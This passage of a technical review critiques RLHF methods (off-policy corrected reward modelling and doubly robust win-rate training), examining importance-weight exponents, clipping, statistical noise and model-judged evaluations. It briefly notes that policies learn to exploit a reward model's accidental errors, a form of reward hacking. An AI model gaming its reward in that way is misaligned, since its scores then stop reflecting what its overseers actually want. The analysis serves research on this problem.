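Changing the KL reference alone gave nearly the same result as the full two-stage method. The length example suggests why this could happen. With $\beta = 1$, refitting the straight line with full importance weights before each new stage raises the average length from 1 to 1.5 and then 1.75, approaching the best value of 2. Keeping the old reward model and moving only the KL reference raises it from 1 to 2 and then 3.

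| Stages | True gain with full refitting | True gain with a new KL reference only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A new reference lets the policy move further. This helps at first but does harm later, when the benefit of refitting would start to show. In the language experiments, the full method kept improving, reaching 74.4% with four stages and 74.9% with five, as it would if the correction worked.

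But the researchers raised the importance weights to the power 0.001. In the length example, weights flattened that much would refit the line to responses with an average length of 0.001 instead of 1. This would change its slope from 1 to 0.9995, so the corrected reward model would be practically the same as the old one. With text, even a pair whose true weight is $e^{-100}$ would keep about 90% of its influence. The researchers describe the exponent as roughly taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, but for their 106-token responses that mean would require an exponent of about 0.009.

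Larger exponents correct more, so if the weights caused the gain, the win rate should change with the exponent in some regular way. In single runs, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no clear trend. Neighbouring settings differed by up to 4.3 points, which also suggests that the 1.1-point difference between the full two-stage method and the new KL reference is well within the noise.

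Another possible explanation is that refitting helps even with equal weights, because a policy learns to exploit the accidental errors of one reward model and a newly trained one makes somewhat different errors. The paper doesn't report a control that refits at each stage without weights while also moving the KL reference, so the evidence is stronger for the whole procedure than for importance weighting itself.

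The researchers tested whether PPO simply had too strong a KL penalty. Weakening the penalty raised the gold model's scores, but not to the level of the full method, whose penalty they hadn't tuned.

### Training on the doubly robust win rate

Xu and colleagues replace the reward model's score with their doubly robust estimate of the win rate against the reference policy, and keep the KL penalty. At each step, the policy generates two or three new responses to a prompt, and the preference model evaluates them. If people liked a logged response more than the preference model predicted, training makes that response more likely.

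Training uses importance weights clipped to between 0.04 and 2.5, because very large weights would make it too noisy. The paper calls this range wide, but it is much tighter than the cap of 100 in its evaluation test. A true weight of 100 counts as 2.5, so the correction for that response is a fortieth of what the theory requires. The proof that either a correct preference model or a correct reference policy is enough doesn't cover the clipped version.

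They tested the method on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter model and on a dialogue dataset with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o mini, rather than people, compared the responses. On summaries, the method clearly beat PPO and DPO. It also beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%. All seven rates are multiples of 0.5%, which would fit 200 comparisons each. If that is the sample size, the standard error is about 3.5 points, and the narrowest of these wins is only about two standard errors from a tie.

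The judge was instructed to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear and kept the main idea. Some of PPO's published summaries copy whole sentences from the post, so this instruction may explain some of its losses.

The results for dialogue were more modest. With a Bradley-Terry preference model, the method beat PPO 57% of the time and roughly tied with DPO. A more general preference model gave the best results on this dataset. On a separate set of general instructions, the method did about as well as versions of DPO designed for noisy labels.

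These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the correction, because the method differs from PPO both in maximising a win rate instead of an average reward and in using the logged choices during training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can still be very noisy when the policy moves far from the reference policy and that they didn't test much larger models.

A better estimator is not necessarily a better training objective. Bhargava and colleagues trained policies on each of their estimators in three small synthetic problems with 1,000 records. The set version of the doubly robust estimator, which was always among the best at ranking policies, came second. DPO was among the best in all three problems, although its latent rewards had ranked policies less accurately. They show only one training run per problem, so the order may be partly due to chance.

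Models rather than people judged the summaries and dialogues in both "Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling" and the tests by Xu and colleagues. In the former, the judge also produced the training labels, so the results show how well a policy can score with a known judge when it is trained against an imperfect copy of that judge. Human preferences are noisier and less consistent. Detecting the 10.7-point gain on TL;DR with human raters would take about 290 comparisons for each of the two policies, or roughly $600 to $6,000 at $1 to $10 per comparison.
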